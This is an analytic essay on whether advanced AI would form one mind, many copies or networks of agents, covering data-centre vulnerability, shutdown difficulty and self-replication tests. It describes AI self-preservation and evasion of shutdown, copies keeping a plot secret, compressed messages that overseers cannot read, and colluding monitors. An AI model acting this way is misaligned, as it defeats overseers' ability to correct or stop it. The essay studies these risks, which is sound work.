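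A larger brain doesn't guarantee greater intelligence, as elephants show: their brains are larger than ours. Ngo's comparison works only if the extra brain tissue is as well organised as the rest. Good wondered whether brains above a certain size might be impossible to organise well, just as businesses and countries can become too large, but he preferred simpler explanations for why human brains aren't bigger, such as the danger of becoming top-heavy.

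Ngo himself sees a drawback to tight integration. Parts that fit together rigidly are hard to rearrange, whereas a group can change its rules for working together. One reader replied that human brains are hard to modify for many reasons that don't apply to AI. Designers could also let agents exchange data at a very high rate instead of communicating in words.

When computers are linked by fast enough connections, the number of minds becomes unclear. Another test from the discussion of Ngo's essay is to imagine cutting every cable between two sets of computers. If both sides kept pursuing goals competently, there were probably two AIs. Good had already concluded that, with tight enough communication, whether there was one machine or several would be "a matter of definition". He wanted only one, under United Nations control, because several might come into conflict. If America and Russia each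 built one, he expected the two machines to meet at a summit and decide to connect themselves. A single mind could therefore arise by merger, even if no project gained a decisive lead.

Ngo expected a single AI to be more goal-directed than an equally intelligent group, because the group's members may have different goals. A single mind also has no AI accomplices that could report its plans. But its developers can retrain it as a whole on a new objective, whereas in a group it may be hard to tell which member deserves credit for a result. Ngo thought the relative danger would depend mainly on how developers trained the group's members, and he did not conclude that either form was generally more dangerous.

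### How far apart the parts can be

Tightly connected parts have to wait for one another's signals, which limits how far apart they can be. The shortest possible delay is the distance divided by the speed of the signal. Light in optical fibre travels about 200,000 km a second, so it takes about 50 milliseconds (ms) to cross a 10,000 km link. Nerve fibres carry signals at only 10 to 100 metres a second, so a signal needs 1.5 to 15 ms to cross a brain 15 cm wide.

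| Path | Distance | One-way delay | Possible round trips per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Across a brain | 15 cm | 1.5 to 15 ms | 33 to 330 |
| Across a building | 200 m | 0.001 ms | 500,000 |
| Between neighbouring buildings | 10 km | 0.05 ms | 10,000 |
| Between continents | 10,000 km | 50 ms | 10 |

These figures leave out the switches and computers along the way. The 10 km row roughly matches the maximum distance within which Epoch AI counts several buildings as one data centre.

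The faster a single mind thinks, the smaller it has to be for its parts to stay as closely connected as those of a brain. In the time a signal takes to cross a brain, light in a fibre travels 300 to 3,000 km, so a machine that thought at human speed could spread its parts across a country with no more delay between them than in a brain. To keep the same proportion between delay and thought, a machine a thousand times faster would have to fit within 0.3 to 3 km, about the size of a large campus, and one a million times faster would have to fit within 0.3 to 3 metres.

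How much distance slows a language model depends on where its designers divide it. A model with 100 layers must run them one after another to produce each word-piece. If every layer had to wait for a signal from another continent, each piece would take at least five seconds, and a passage of 400 pieces would take more than half an hour. Inside one building, the same waits would add only a tenth of a millisecond per piece. But the designers could put the first 50 layers on one continent and the rest on another. Each piece would then need one round trip of 100 ms, so the model could write nearly ten pieces a second, faster than most people read.

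With a delay of 50 ms, a system therefore cannot run thousands of steps a second if each step depends on an answer from far away. Controlling a robot's hand is also awkward, since a dropped cup falls 5 cm during the round trip. Planning the robot's route would still work, and for research the delay is negligible. An agent that works alone for an hour and then sends its results loses about 0.001% of its time.

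Training across continents depends more on how much data the link can carry than on signal delay. Updates to a trillion weights, at 16 bits each, total 16 trillion bits. A link that carries 100 billion bits a second takes 160 seconds to send them, more than 3,000 times the signal delay. Developers can buy more fibre, compress the updates or share them less often. For physical reasons, very fast, tightly connected thought works best in one building, but not every large AI project has to stay at one site.

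### Data centres as targets

The largest single sites use as much electricity as cities. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) ranked the Anthropic-Amazon site at New Carlisle first in November 2026, with about 1,037 megawatts (MW) for its computing hardware. Colossus 2 had 946 MW and OpenAI's Stargate Abilene had 824 MW. The city of San Diego uses about 800 MW on average. Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin should reach about 2,263 MW in 2028. Epoch expects about 80% of its estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

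A data centre this big is hard to hide. Epoch AI finds the sites through satellite images, building permits and company announcements, and sometimes through drone or thermal images. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* even gives an estimate for Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia, which has about 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2. An intelligence agency could presumably learn much more.

A large site is also easy to disconnect, at least in principle. Its operator can switch off the machines, and a government can order the electricity company to cut the supply. Such an order may become less useful. Uptime Institute's *Giant data center power plans reach extreme levels* (2026) found that the largest proposed campuses would build and run their own off-grid power. Troops could still close a fuel pipeline or occupy a control room. A mind that fills such a site also can't grow quickly, because it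 has to wait for people to deliver more chips.

These weaknesses matter less if the mind needs only a small part of the building. Epoch points out that one site can run many jobs for different users. Suppose a dangerous model could run on one rack of chips that draws 130 kilowatts. New Carlisle would have enough power for about 8,000 such racks, and the model could also run in an ordinary data centre that nobody would notice in satellite images. But it would then have no advantage of scale over other models running on a single rack, and it's difficult to see how one mind could be both enormous and easy to hide.

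Knowing where a data centre is doesn't reveal what the AI inside intends. Satellite images can show how many cooling units the site has, but not whether the AI is designing medicines or planning a takeover. The operator would need strong evidence of a planned takeover before closing a site that many customers depended on, and a capable AI would try to hide that evidence.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, bases a policy on the vulnerability of data centres. The policy's name, mutual assured AI malfunction, comes from the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. If one country tried to gain dominance through AI, its rivals would threaten to sabotage the project. They could begin with spying and covert tampering, move on to cyberattacks against power or cooling, and finally bomb the data centre. Rivals would have a motive whether they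 expected the project to succeed or to lose control of its AI, since either could be disastrous for them. The proposal also favours building data centres far from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people.

The political scientist Jason Ross Arnold has objected that governments may not be able to observe the progress they are supposed to deter. Reasoning models support his objection, because they show that a new training method can matter as much as a new data centre. A government might strike too late if it waited for clear evidence, or bomb an ordinary business if it acted on a rumour. Hendrycks and his co-authors rely on espionage to reduce this problem. Spies inside a company, or hackers in its systems, could learn far more than satellite images show.

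Retaliation is a more serious difficulty. A missile attack on a data centre in the United States or China could start a war between nuclear powers, so a threat to attack may not be believable until the danger from AI looks at least as bad as that war. Cyberattacks are less risky, but a company can repair the damage. There are also many possible targets. Uptime Institute counted more than 350 campus projects of over 100 MW publicly announced since early 2021. Destroying the largest site might delay a project by months without ending it.

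Deterrence works on governments because they understand threats and don't want to lose their cities. An AI that had escaped its developers' control might not care about threats or cities. The ability to destroy its data centre would still be valuable, but only if the AI had not already spread to other computers. The host government might welcome such an attack or carry it out itself.

If companies and governments took the threat of attack seriously, they would have good reason to divide their AI among many sites. Signal delays between sites would rule out some very fast thinking, but an AI research project could carry on almost as before. The threat of attack might then make a single giant mind less likely by encouraging forms of AI that are much harder to bomb.

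## Many copies of one AI system

The easiest way to divide an AI among many sites is to copy it. A company that has trained one general-purpose AI worker can run a thousand copies as soon as it has enough chips. In *AGIs as collectives*, Ngo expected companies to have strong incentives to copy an AGI even if they had trained only one. More copies can do more work, and they work faster if they share what they learn. He used the term "collective AGI" for a group of AIs that work together much as people do.

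He thought it might be useful to treat such a group as one AGI because of how humans came to dominate chimpanzees. No single human was intelligent enough to take over the world, but millions of people passed on and improved one another's knowledge until humans as a group were far more capable than any member. Someone who tested only one copy of an AI could therefore underestimate the danger posed by the group.

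Each member of a collective AGI is generally intelligent and can swap roles with the others. By contrast, each module of a single mind does one kind of job, as does each service in Comprehensive AI Services, a model in which specialised AIs link up to complete tasks. Members of a collective are fairly alike, may start out identical, and could each have large-scale goals of their own. They cooperate because it suits their individual incentives, whereas developers train the modules of a single mind together on one objective. Because members can replace one another, a collective of a thousand copies loses only a thousandth of its labour when one fails, while a network of services may lose the ability to translate if its translation service fails.

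### Ngo's comparison

Ngo compared a collective with a single AGI that could do as much high-level work, such as scientific research and strategic planning. With capability held equal, four differences relevant to safety remain.

Interpretability is how easily people can work out what a system is thinking. Members of a collective need a common language, which overseers might be able to read, whereas the modules of a single mind may develop private signals. Ngo suggested limiting how much data members could exchange, to keep their messages readable. Donald Hobson, who commented on the essay, thought a limit would force the AIs to send only what mattered most but could also backfire, because they would compress their messages. A well-compressed message looks like random noise to anyone without the program that unpacks it.

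A collective is also more flexible. Ngo pointed out that a group's rules help it solve problems, just as a well-organised debate makes it easier to see who is right. If a thousand copies found their way of checking results too slow, they could agree on a better one the same day without retraining, but they could drop a safety rule just as quickly.

Retraining a group is harder because an agent that starts to learn a new skill may get in the others' way. This lowers the group's reward, so the agent learns to give up the skill. Developers who work with exact copies can instead retrain one copy on its own and replace all the others with it. That would correct a fault they could see in a single copy, but it might miss one that appeared only when hundreds of copies worked together.

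The last difference is agency, or how strongly a system pursues goals. Conflicting aims may weaken a collective's pursuit of any one goal, but Ngo thought competition between members could also push the group towards dangerous behaviour. For example, companies compete for land and timber, which makes chimpanzees less safe even if no company wants to harm them.

These differences don't all favour the same form, and nobody knows how large they are. Even if developers trained both forms in the same way, Ngo found it unclear which one people should prefer. He reasoned that the main arguments for AI risk assume properties such as agency and unlimited goals, so an AI with less of them should be safer. Wei Dai, another commenter, disputed this use of "safer", replying that most kinds of AGI are probably unsafe and that perhaps only a few specific designs would lead to a good future. On that view,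 making a bad design slightly less goal-directed would achieve little.

### One agent or many

Hobson doubted that there is a real division between one AI and several, and suggested two tests to make the distinction clearer. The first is whether the AIs have conflicting goals, so that each has to treat the others as players in a game. An AI that randomised its actions to stop another from predicting them would be in such a game. The second test is to cut the cables between two sets of computers.

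The tests give different counts for the thousand copies in a data centre. If all of them have the goal of finishing the same job for the same employer, they count as one agent because their goals do not conflict. But they count as at least two if 500 copies on each side would carry on with the job after somebody cut the cables between two halves of the building. This combination would make the copies hard to stop, because humans could not play them off against one another, as they might with rival AIs, or disable them all by breaking one machine, as they might with a robot.

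Copies of one AI system can have conflicting goals, depending on what those goals refer to. Suppose a server has room for only one more process. Two copies have reason to compete for it if each has the goal of keeping itself running, but not if their goal is to keep their shared weights in use, because running either copy would achieve that. People can also create a conflict by giving copies different employers. If a buyer and a seller use the same model to negotiate the price of a house, the two copies have identical weights but opposite instructions.

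Hobson listed degrees of similarity between copies, from AIs identical in every bit, to AIs that share some earlier memories, to AIs with the same design but different training. A large population would probably contain several of these kinds, so parts of it might behave like one agent while other parts did not.

### What an AI gains from copying

Training is the expensive part of making a capable AI, and a developer pays for it once. After that, each additional copy needs only a computer to run on, while each new human engineer needs about twenty years of upbringing and education. A thousand copies working around the clock at human speed put in 168,000 hours a week, the same as 4,200 people working 40 hours each.

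In the Google DeepMind report *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) point out that a copy can include an AI's memories as well as its weights. A company could let one copy spend months learning how a particular factory works, then start a hundred that remember those months, and stop them when the work runs out. Copies with identical networks could also pool their learning by averaging the changes that each one's experience would make to its weights. Sharing experience has limits, because seeing a record of someone else's actions does not always teach as much as acting.

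The number of copies could grow very quickly. Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective computing power, which combines better chips, more spending and more efficient programs, grows about tenfold a year. At that rate, it would grow ten-billion-fold in ten years, enough to run more copies than there are people for each AI running today. They treat this as an extrapolation, which assumes that investors will keep multiplying their spending by two and a half every year for another decade.

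Copies may also have unusually good reasons to trust one another. In the prisoner's dilemma, a standard problem in game theory, two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. Suppose each gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and the other player gets nothing. Defecting scores higher whatever the other player does. But if the other player is a copy that makes the same choice with probability *p*, a player that cooperates can expect 3*p* points, and one that defects can expect *p* + 5(1 − *p*), or 5 − 4*p*. Cooperating has the higher expected score when *p* is above 5/7, or about 71%.

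Philosophers disagree about whether this is a sound reason to cooperate, since one copy's choice does not cause the other's. An AI that rejected the reasoning might still cooperate because it shared its copies' goals. People also disagree about how much cooperation would help the copies. Wei Dai pointed Ngo to an essay claiming that AGI would greatly increase economies of scale. Ngo doubted that lower coordination costs would matter much, because he expected differences in intelligence between AIs to matter more.

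It is less clear that a group of copies can solve problems that one copy can't. Genewein and colleagues attribute the collective intelligence of human organisations mainly to parallel work and to the diversity that comes from specialisation. Today's AI groups mostly benefit from parallel work, and their specialists are often the same general model with different instructions. Whether such groups can gain much more is an open question. Suppose each of 100 researchers has a 1% chance of thinking of the idea that solves a problem. The chance that at least one succeeds is 63% if they think independently, but close to 1% if they are copies that all follow the same line of thought.

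### Shared flaws and separate memories

Copies of a model share its mistakes as well as its abilities. Suppose a reviewer misses a certain kind of error 10% of the time. Three reviewers who fail independently will all miss it only 0.1% of the time, but three copies with the same blind spot will all miss it 10% of the time. A thousand copies could therefore confidently agree on a flawed plan, because none of them provides an independent check.

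Human defenders could exploit the similarity between copies. If investigators captured one copy of a hostile AI, they could run it thousands of times in a simulated world and look for a message that confused it or a trap it failed to notice. Whatever worked on that copy would probably work on most of the others. A human army is harder to defeat this way, because a lie that fools one general may not fool another.

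Shared flaws are just as dangerous to defenders who rely on AI. Many developers use AI to monitor AI, and the cheapest monitor is often another copy of the same model. If training has given the model a hidden goal, the monitor will probably have it too.

The same similarity could help copies keep a plot secret. A thousand human helpers could hardly do so, but a thousand copies that reason the same way will either all report the plot or all stay silent. If one copy has a 1% chance of reporting it, the chance of secrecy stays at 99% however many copies there are. Real copies would differ slightly. If differences in what they had read gave each one an extra 0.1% chance of reporting it, the chance that all thousand stayed silent would drop to about 36%.

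Copies begin to differ as soon as they start work, because each reads different documents and receives different instructions. One may spend a week talking with a persuasive customer or read a web page written to mislead it. Genewein and colleagues write that large networks of AIs will have to solve problems including persuasion that spreads from agent to agent and members that secretly work against the group.

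Copies also have to read a lot to stay coordinated. If a thousand copies each wrote 10,000 words of notes a day, they would produce 10 million words, and a model that could hold 750,000 words in mind at once could take in 7.5% of them. Genewein and colleagues imagine an AI chief executive that can in some sense talk to every employee, reducing the need for layers of managers. It could do this by running many copies of itself, but those copies would then have to share what each had learned. This difficulty does not always prevent a group from acting together, since hundreds of agents coordinated in the July 2026 attack on the AI company Hugging Face.

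### Viruses and Bitcoin

The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy believes that nobody can control superintelligent AI indefinitely, and he thinks it is silly to suppose that people could simply switch it off. *Top 10 Most compelling arguments against Superintelligent AI*, a blog post about one of his podcast interviews, quotes him inviting doubters to turn off a computer virus or the Bitcoin network, which both run on many machines and have no central switch. A superintelligent AI could also copy itself onto many machines, and it would be more intelligent than the people trying to stop it. According to the post, shutting down Bitcoin would mean shutting down the internet, and even that might not be enough.

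The virus analogy is flawed because a frontier model could be a million times larger than a typical virus. A virus uses so little of a computer's power that the owner may never notice it, while a frontier model would use all of the machine's capacity, if it fitted at all. A program can also survive without being powerful. Some old viruses still circulate on neglected computers years after their release, but they do little harm because most owners have installed protection. A hostile AI reduced to a few forgotten machines would be hard to eradicate, but it would not control the world.

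Bitcoin is a better analogy for an AI that people want to keep. Its network survives because thousands of people choose to run it, many of them for money. When China banned Bitcoin mining in 2021, the network lost around half its computing power, then recovered within months as miners set up elsewhere. Even a powerful government could not shut down a system that had willing hosts in other countries. An AI that earned money for its hosts might have the same protection, but they would want to remove one that used up their electricity and gave them nothing.

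Switching off the running copies of an AI system would still leave the files that store its weights. Weights on an unplugged disk use no electricity and give off no signal, and they can't do anything until a person or a program loads them onto suitable chips. A shutdown could therefore leave a risk that lasts for years, much as a laboratory can keep a virus in a freezer after an epidemic has ended.

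### The hardware a copy needs

Most leading companies do not publish the size of their best models. If one has a trillion weights and stores each in 8 bits, or one byte, the file is 1,000 gigabytes (GB). The table compares it with two smaller models stored the same way. The last two columns give the time needed to send the weights over a fast office connection of one gigabit a second and a home connection that uploads 20 megabits a second.

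| Number of weights | File size | What one copy could run on | Sent from an office | Sent from a home |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 billion | 9 GB | A good home computer | 72 seconds | 1 hour |
| 27 billion | 27 GB | One high-end chip | 3.6 minutes | 3 hours |
| 1 trillion | 1,000 GB | A server with eight high-end chips | 2.2 hours | 4.6 days |

A server with eight chips of 180 GB each has room for the largest of these models and some working memory. It draws about 14 kilowatts, as much as 30 Figure 03 robots at peak performance. One server can run many copies at once because they can share the weights in its memory. If it can run 50, a thousand copies need 20 servers in one building, but a thousand servers if each copy is in a different place. Dispersing them fully would therefore take 50 times as much hardware, and a thousand owners would have to fail to notice somebody else's program on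 some of their most expensive equipment.

By contrast, copying is very easy when servers are concentrated in one place. The New Carlisle site has enough power for about 74,000 such servers, which could run 3.7 million copies. An AI trying to run many copies of itself therefore has a strong reason to stay in large data centers, where it is easiest to find.

The AI could instead divide one copy among many ordinary computers. If each had a graphics card with 24 GB of memory, 42 of them could hold a trillion weights. Every word-piece would have to pass through all 42 in turn. At 20 milliseconds for each transfer, a passage of 400 pieces would take more than five minutes. Home computers are also unreliable. If each were available 95% of the time, all 42 would be available at once only 12% of the time. Keeping a second computer for every part would raise this to 90%, but would double the number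 of machines that someone might notice.

Smaller AI models, at least, can also be trained across many sites. In 2025 the company Prime Intellect made INTELLECT-2 by further training an existing 32-billion-weight model with the help of contributors' computers around the world. The contributors' machines each produced practice answers independently, and a set of trusted machines updated the weights. This method suits a project with willing participants, but a fugitive AI would have to train in secret on computers whose owners might disconnect them at any moment.

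The hardware barrier will probably fall. Genewein and colleagues conservatively estimate that the computing power needed for a fixed AI task drops by at least a factor of four each year. At that rate, a job that needs eight chips today would need the equivalent of one of those chips in eighteen months. Dispersed copies would still be less capable than the best models in data centres, as would self-contained robots. But an AI could do serious damage without being the best, for example if attacking computer systems remains easier than defending them.

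### Tests of self-replication

Researchers have begun to measure whether models can copy themselves without help. In December 2025 the AI Security Institute, a British government body, published its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers tests of the separate skills this would require. On 11 of the institute's 20 evaluations, the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time. By the summer of 2025, two models succeeded more than 60% of the time. They did best on simplified versions of the early stages, such as obtaining money and computing power, and struggled to install a copy and keep it running.

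A model that can often complete each step of replication may still rarely complete the whole task. If replication took five steps and a model had a 60% chance of succeeding at each, it would complete all five only about 8% of the time. The AI Security Institute judged that models were unlikely to succeed in real conditions, where they would also have to avoid detection. It had no evidence that any model had tried to replicate spontaneously.

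Newer experiments have tested the whole sequence. In May 2026 Palisade Research, an American AI safety organisation, reported that models had placed working copies on other computers, as Antena 3's *Autoreplicarea inteligenței artificiale nu mai e SF* describes. Palisade had instructed the models to do this and had deliberately made the computers vulnerable. Two versions of Qwen, an Alibaba model whose weights anyone can download, copied themselves in 19% and 33% of attempts. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest success rate, 81%, and GPT-5.4 succeeded in 33% of attempts, but both installed Qwen because their own weights are not public. To copy itself, Claude would first have had to steal its weights from Anthropic.

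In one run, the smaller Qwen model spread across computers in four countries in 2 hours and 41 minutes, or about 54 minutes for each of the three stages. If the number of copies doubled every 54 minutes, one copy would become a million in 18 hours, but this could not happen in practice because each copy needed a vulnerable computer and its own high-end chip. Jamieson O'Reilly, a security specialist quoted in Futurism's *Researchers Alarmed by AI That Can Self-Replicate Into Another Machine*, compared the test environments to "soft jelly" and said that even moderate monitoring might have changed the result. He also thought that sending 100 GB through a company's network for every new copy would be very noticeable.

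Smaller models would attract less attention. *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (Zhou and Freeman, 2026) reports experiments at Anthropic with cheap internet-connected devices such as television boxes. A model with 9 billion weights ran on eight of the nine types of hardware the researchers tried. Models with up to 30 billion weights could complete many of the individual steps of self-replication but made mistakes when combining them. GLM-5.2 and stronger models completed the whole sequence in simplified tests with some security steps removed, according to The Straits Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centres*. Zhou and Freeman expect small models to reach the same level by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their past rate.

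They found no central point from which anyone could shut down such a population, but they also expected it to grow slowly, with a doubling time of days. If it doubled every three days, one copy would become a thousand in a month and a million in two months. To stop that growth, defenders would have to remove about a fifth of the copies every day. This might be feasible if manufacturers could update the devices remotely, but it might be very difficult if nobody had maintained them for years.

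These results support part of Yampolskiy's claim. A small AI on neglected devices may soon be very hard to eliminate, but the models that fit there are much weaker than the best ones. The strongest models need expensive chips, and the companies that own those chips can shut the models down. A capable AI might therefore be safer from shutdown if it stayed with its developer and became so useful that the developer would find it hard to switch it off.

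## Networks of different AI systems, firms and people

Nobody can retrain or stop all the agents in a market where AI agents from many firms buy and sell work, whereas the developer of a thousand copies of one model can in principle retrain or stop them all. Such a market might come to act as one very capable agent, but only if its members coordinated well. Even if the market as a whole pursued no goal, its members' separate decisions might together leave people powerless.

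### Patchwork AGI

Tomašev and colleagues argue that general intelligence may appear in a group of AI agents with complementary skills before any single system has it. They reason that a frontier model is too expensive for most jobs, so businesses choose something cheaper that is good enough. Suppose, with invented prices, that a frontier model costs $1 per task, a specialist costs 5 cents, and specialists can handle 950 of a company's 1,000 tasks. Using the frontier model for every task costs $1,000. Using it only for the 50 tasks that specialists can't handle brings the total to $97.50, which gives the company a good reason to pay for software that picks an agent for each task.

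They expect specialists to stay slightly cheaper even if frontier models become much cheaper, but the incentive to combine them would then be weak. If the frontier price fell to 6 cents, the company would pay $60 for using the frontier model alone and $50.50 for the mixture. The software that assigns the tasks might cost more than the $9.50 saved. The premise that agents differ in what they can access is stronger. One can search company filings and another can run code, and they would still have different permissions if prices fell.

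Their example is a financial report. Agent A, the orchestrator, has agent B search for market news and company filings. Agent C extracts figures such as revenue and net income from the filings, and agent D writes and runs code to find trends in them. Agent A then combines the results into a summary. Together, the agents can produce a financial analysis that none of them could produce alone. This is still a long way from AGI, which would need a similar arrangement for nearly every task that people routinely do. Agent A must also already understand financial reports well enough to divide up the work.

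Agents from different firms also need a common way to communicate. Anthropic's Model Context Protocol connects AI systems to data and tools, and Google's Agent2Agent protocol lets agents communicate with one another. If 1,000 agents each needed a separate connector for each of 1,000 tools, they would need a million connectors. A common standard reduces that to 2,000, one for each agent and each tool. Tomašev and colleagues think such standards may matter as much as the agents' own skills. The network will stay sparse if connecting agents remains expensive, but they fear that adoption could outpace safety measures if it becomes almost free. The first parts of such a network are already appearing, since organisations are rapidly deploying AI agents, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (2026).

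A company can test a single model before releasing it, but nobody releases a patchwork AGI, and it may have no clear moment of arrival. Skills might accumulate gradually as agents join the network, or a better orchestrator might suddenly make the existing agents far more useful together. Tomašev and colleagues warn that people might not recognise that AGI had emerged. They suggest watching for networks that routinely solve problems no member can solve alone, and for groups of agents that form stable, unusually busy connections. This would require access to the traffic between firms, which firms generally keep private.

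Testing each agent separately would not be enough to assure the safety of the whole system, a gap that *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (2026) describes. Suppose a burglar asks one agent for a museum's floor plan, another for its guards' working hours and a third to hire a van. An agent that would refuse to plan a burglary might carry out any of these requests, because each looks harmless on its own.

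### Drexler's services

The idea owes a lot to Comprehensive AI Services (CAIS), a model by the engineer Eric Drexler. Drexler (2019) objected in *Reframing Superintelligence* that researchers usually imagined superintelligence as something like a mind that pursues goals. He preferred to study AI systems as products of research and development that perform tasks.

*AI Services (CAIS)*, a reference page on the LessWrong forum, defines a service as an AI system that does a limited job within a fixed budget of time and resources. A translation service, for example, translates a contract and then stops. It has no reason to acquire more computers to translate every contract in the world.

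Research and development also consists of tasks, so AI could gradually automate the creation of new services. In the slides for a 2019 workshop, *The Comprehensive AI Services framework*, Drexler argued that automated service development is itself a form of general intelligence. If no existing service could do what a customer needed, the system would develop one that could. It could also develop agents, but Drexler did not think progress required them, as shown in a passage that Pablo (2022) quotes on the EA Forum.

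The agents in a patchwork AGI are more independent than the services in Drexler's CAIS, which finish their work and stop. They may own money, choose suppliers and keep trading. CAIS becomes general by developing missing services, whereas a patchwork can become general by combining skills its members already have. Drexler also meant CAIS partly as a recommendation, because bounded services looked easier to control than a single goal-driven mind. Tomašev and colleagues worry most about a network that becomes generally intelligent without anyone designing it to.

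Drexler later judged, in *Reframing Superintelligence + LLMs + 4 years*, that his abstract model fitted reality quite well, although he had not anticipated anything like language models. His model seems to fit less well where he expected bounded services. Many of today's specialist systems are general models with special instructions, and there is obvious demand for an agent that its owner can tell to make money. An economy could function without such agents, but a company that prefers bounded services can't stop its competitors from buying agents.

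### Does intelligence grow through society?

In *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026) argue that the traditional picture of one mind improving itself to godlike intelligence is almost certainly wrong. They expect intelligence to grow as a city does, through interactions among billions of people and eventually trillions of AI agents.

Some of their evidence comes from single models. An earlier study by Evans, Agüera y Arcas and others found that the written reasoning of two models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, often resembles a discussion in which participants with different viewpoints question, check and reconcile one another's claims. They call this a "society of thought". Accuracy on hard problems improved when the researchers encouraged this conversation, so it seems to help the models reason. Nobody had trained the models to hold such discussions,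 and conversational behaviour increased even when training rewarded only correct answers.

This finding supports a single large mind at least as well as it supports a network. One set of weights produces all the viewpoints, and the model can read everything written from each of them. If debate improves reasoning and one model can hold the debate by itself, developers have less reason to connect models from different firms.

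Evans and colleagues also appeal to history. They write that primate intelligence grew with the size of social groups, and that language later let people build on knowledge from earlier generations. Writing, law and bureaucracy then created institutions that could plan beyond anyone's lifetime. A Sumerian scribe who kept grain accounts did not understand their effect on the whole economy, but the accounting system worked anyway.

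These examples show that a group can do things that none of its members can do or even understand. They are much weaker evidence about how AI will develop, because there are only a few of them and our ancestors had no alternative to cooperating. A tribe could not give one member a brain ten times larger, whereas AI developers have been enlarging individual minds for years. The primate example also gives groups only part of the credit, because the usual hypothesis is that life in larger groups favoured larger individual brains. History therefore gives good reason to take groups of AIs seriously, but little reason to think that a single AI could not develop the same abilities first.

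### Disempowerment without a culprit

The scribe also illustrates the danger that people can keep a system running without knowing what it will lead to. The AI researcher Andrew Critch developed this idea in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021), which tells several stories in which AI leads to human extinction but no single person or machine is the cause.

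Critch defines a robust agent-agnostic process as one that does not depend much on which agents carry out which parts of it. His most obvious examples are wars and economies. Thomas Krendl Gilbert, who helped with the concept, wrote in a comment that roles such as producer and consumer explain the outcome better than particular agents do. If one bank refuses to finance a profitable but harmful mine, another probably will, and punishing that bank may only create an opening for a third.

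In one of Critch's stories, competition pushes companies to automate their management as well as their production. The companies trade more and more with one another, until they form a "production web" that needs nothing from companies outside it. The companies keep producing after their human directors have lost track of the work, and eventually use up resources that people need to live.

Companies' AIs could cause harm even if each one faithfully served its company's shareholders, who presumably want to stay alive. A company can benefit its own shareholders while spreading the damage over everyone. Suppose 1,000 companies can each adopt a practice that earns $1 million and causes $5 million of damage, shared equally among the shareholders of all 1,000. A company that adopts it makes its own shareholders richer, because they bear only $5,000 of the damage it causes. But if every company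 adopts it, each group of shareholders gains $1 million and loses $5 million, a net loss of $4 million.

Governments have solved problems like this before, for example by agreeing to phase out chemicals that damaged the ozone layer. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, questions whether they would still do so if people were no longer economically important. Economies, states and cultures serve human interests partly because they need people to take part in them. Companies need workers and customers, and states need taxpayers, soldiers and officials. If AI could fill these roles, institutions would have much less reason to look after people, even if every AI followed its instructions.

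Losses in one area could also speed up losses in another. Companies that earned most of their money from AI could spend more on lobbying, and a government that drew most of its taxes from those companies might ignore voters who wanted to restrain the companies. AI systems could meanwhile write much of what those voters read.

Oil-rich countries offer a partial test of whether governments stay accountable when they depend less on their citizens. Many of these governments can fund themselves without taxing citizens heavily, and many give little weight to what citizens want. But Norway had strong democratic institutions before it found oil and has kept them, so a government can stay accountable when it relies less on its people's taxes. Norway still needs Norwegians to run its ministries, courts and army, however, and no country has yet tried to do without people in all of these roles.

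A network of firms has extensive physical reach, because its members already own the factories, lorries and power stations that an escaped AI would have to acquire. It is also hard to switch off. An official could disconnect one AI agent, but disconnecting all of them might stop wages and food deliveries. The network's control would count as a takeover only once people could no longer reverse it. While people still own the firms and elect the governments, they can change course if they notice the problem in time and agree on what to do. There is little evidence for such a process. Another of Critch's readers wanted a study of the causes and effects of a single real example, which would make the argument much more convincing.

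### Collusion and cascades

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond et al., 2025) identifies three ways in which groups of AI agents can fail. Agents with the same goal may not manage to coordinate, agents with different goals may come into conflict, and agents may collude, which means cooperating when people want them to compete.

Collusion does not require a secret agreement. Tomašev and colleagues point to economic research in which pricing algorithms learned to keep prices above the competitive level just by observing the market. An algorithm that cuts its price gains customers briefly, then loses the advantage when its rival cuts prices too. After enough repetitions, both may learn to keep prices high without sending each other any messages for an investigator to find. AI agents that inspect one another's work could collude in a similar way if each learned that it is inspected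 more leniently when it is lenient itself.

Errors can also spread from agent to agent. Suppose that each agent sends its results to ten others, and that each recipient catches a mistake 95% of the time. Each mistake then causes an average of 0.5 more, for a total of about two, including the first. If the catch rate drops modestly, to 85%, each mistake causes an average of 1.5 more, and the number keeps growing until something stops it.

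Financial markets have already had fast cascades. On 6 May 2010, automated trading contributed to a "flash crash" in which the Dow Jones index fell about 9%, much of it within minutes, and recovered most of the loss the same day. Stock exchanges use circuit breakers, which halt trading when prices fall too fast, and Tomašev and colleagues propose similar ones for markets of AI agents. A cascade is dangerous, but it is more like an accident than a takeover because no person or AI ends up in control.

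### Teams against single agents

A network of AI systems, firms and people can act as one capable agent only if it gains more from cooperation than it loses to coordination. Researchers have tested this on a small scale by giving the same tasks to single agents and to teams of agents.

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) reports the broadest comparison of single agents and teams. It covers 260 combinations of model, team design and benchmark, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Single agents and teams had the same tools, instructions and total computing budget. In independent teams, the members worked without communicating, and a program joined their answers without comparing them. Centralised teams had an orchestrator, decentralised teams debated, and hybrid teams had an orchestrator and also debated. The table shows how far the best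 and worst team designs scored above or below the single agent on each benchmark.

| Type of task | Single agent's score | Best team design | Worst team design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +80.8% | +57% |
| Web research | 31.8% | +9.2% | −35% |
| Office work | 62.9% | +5.6% | −11% |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | +1.7% | −19.2% |
| Fixing software | 52.2% | −2.1% | −14.9% |
| Planning in Minecraft | 56.8% | −39.1% | −70.0% |

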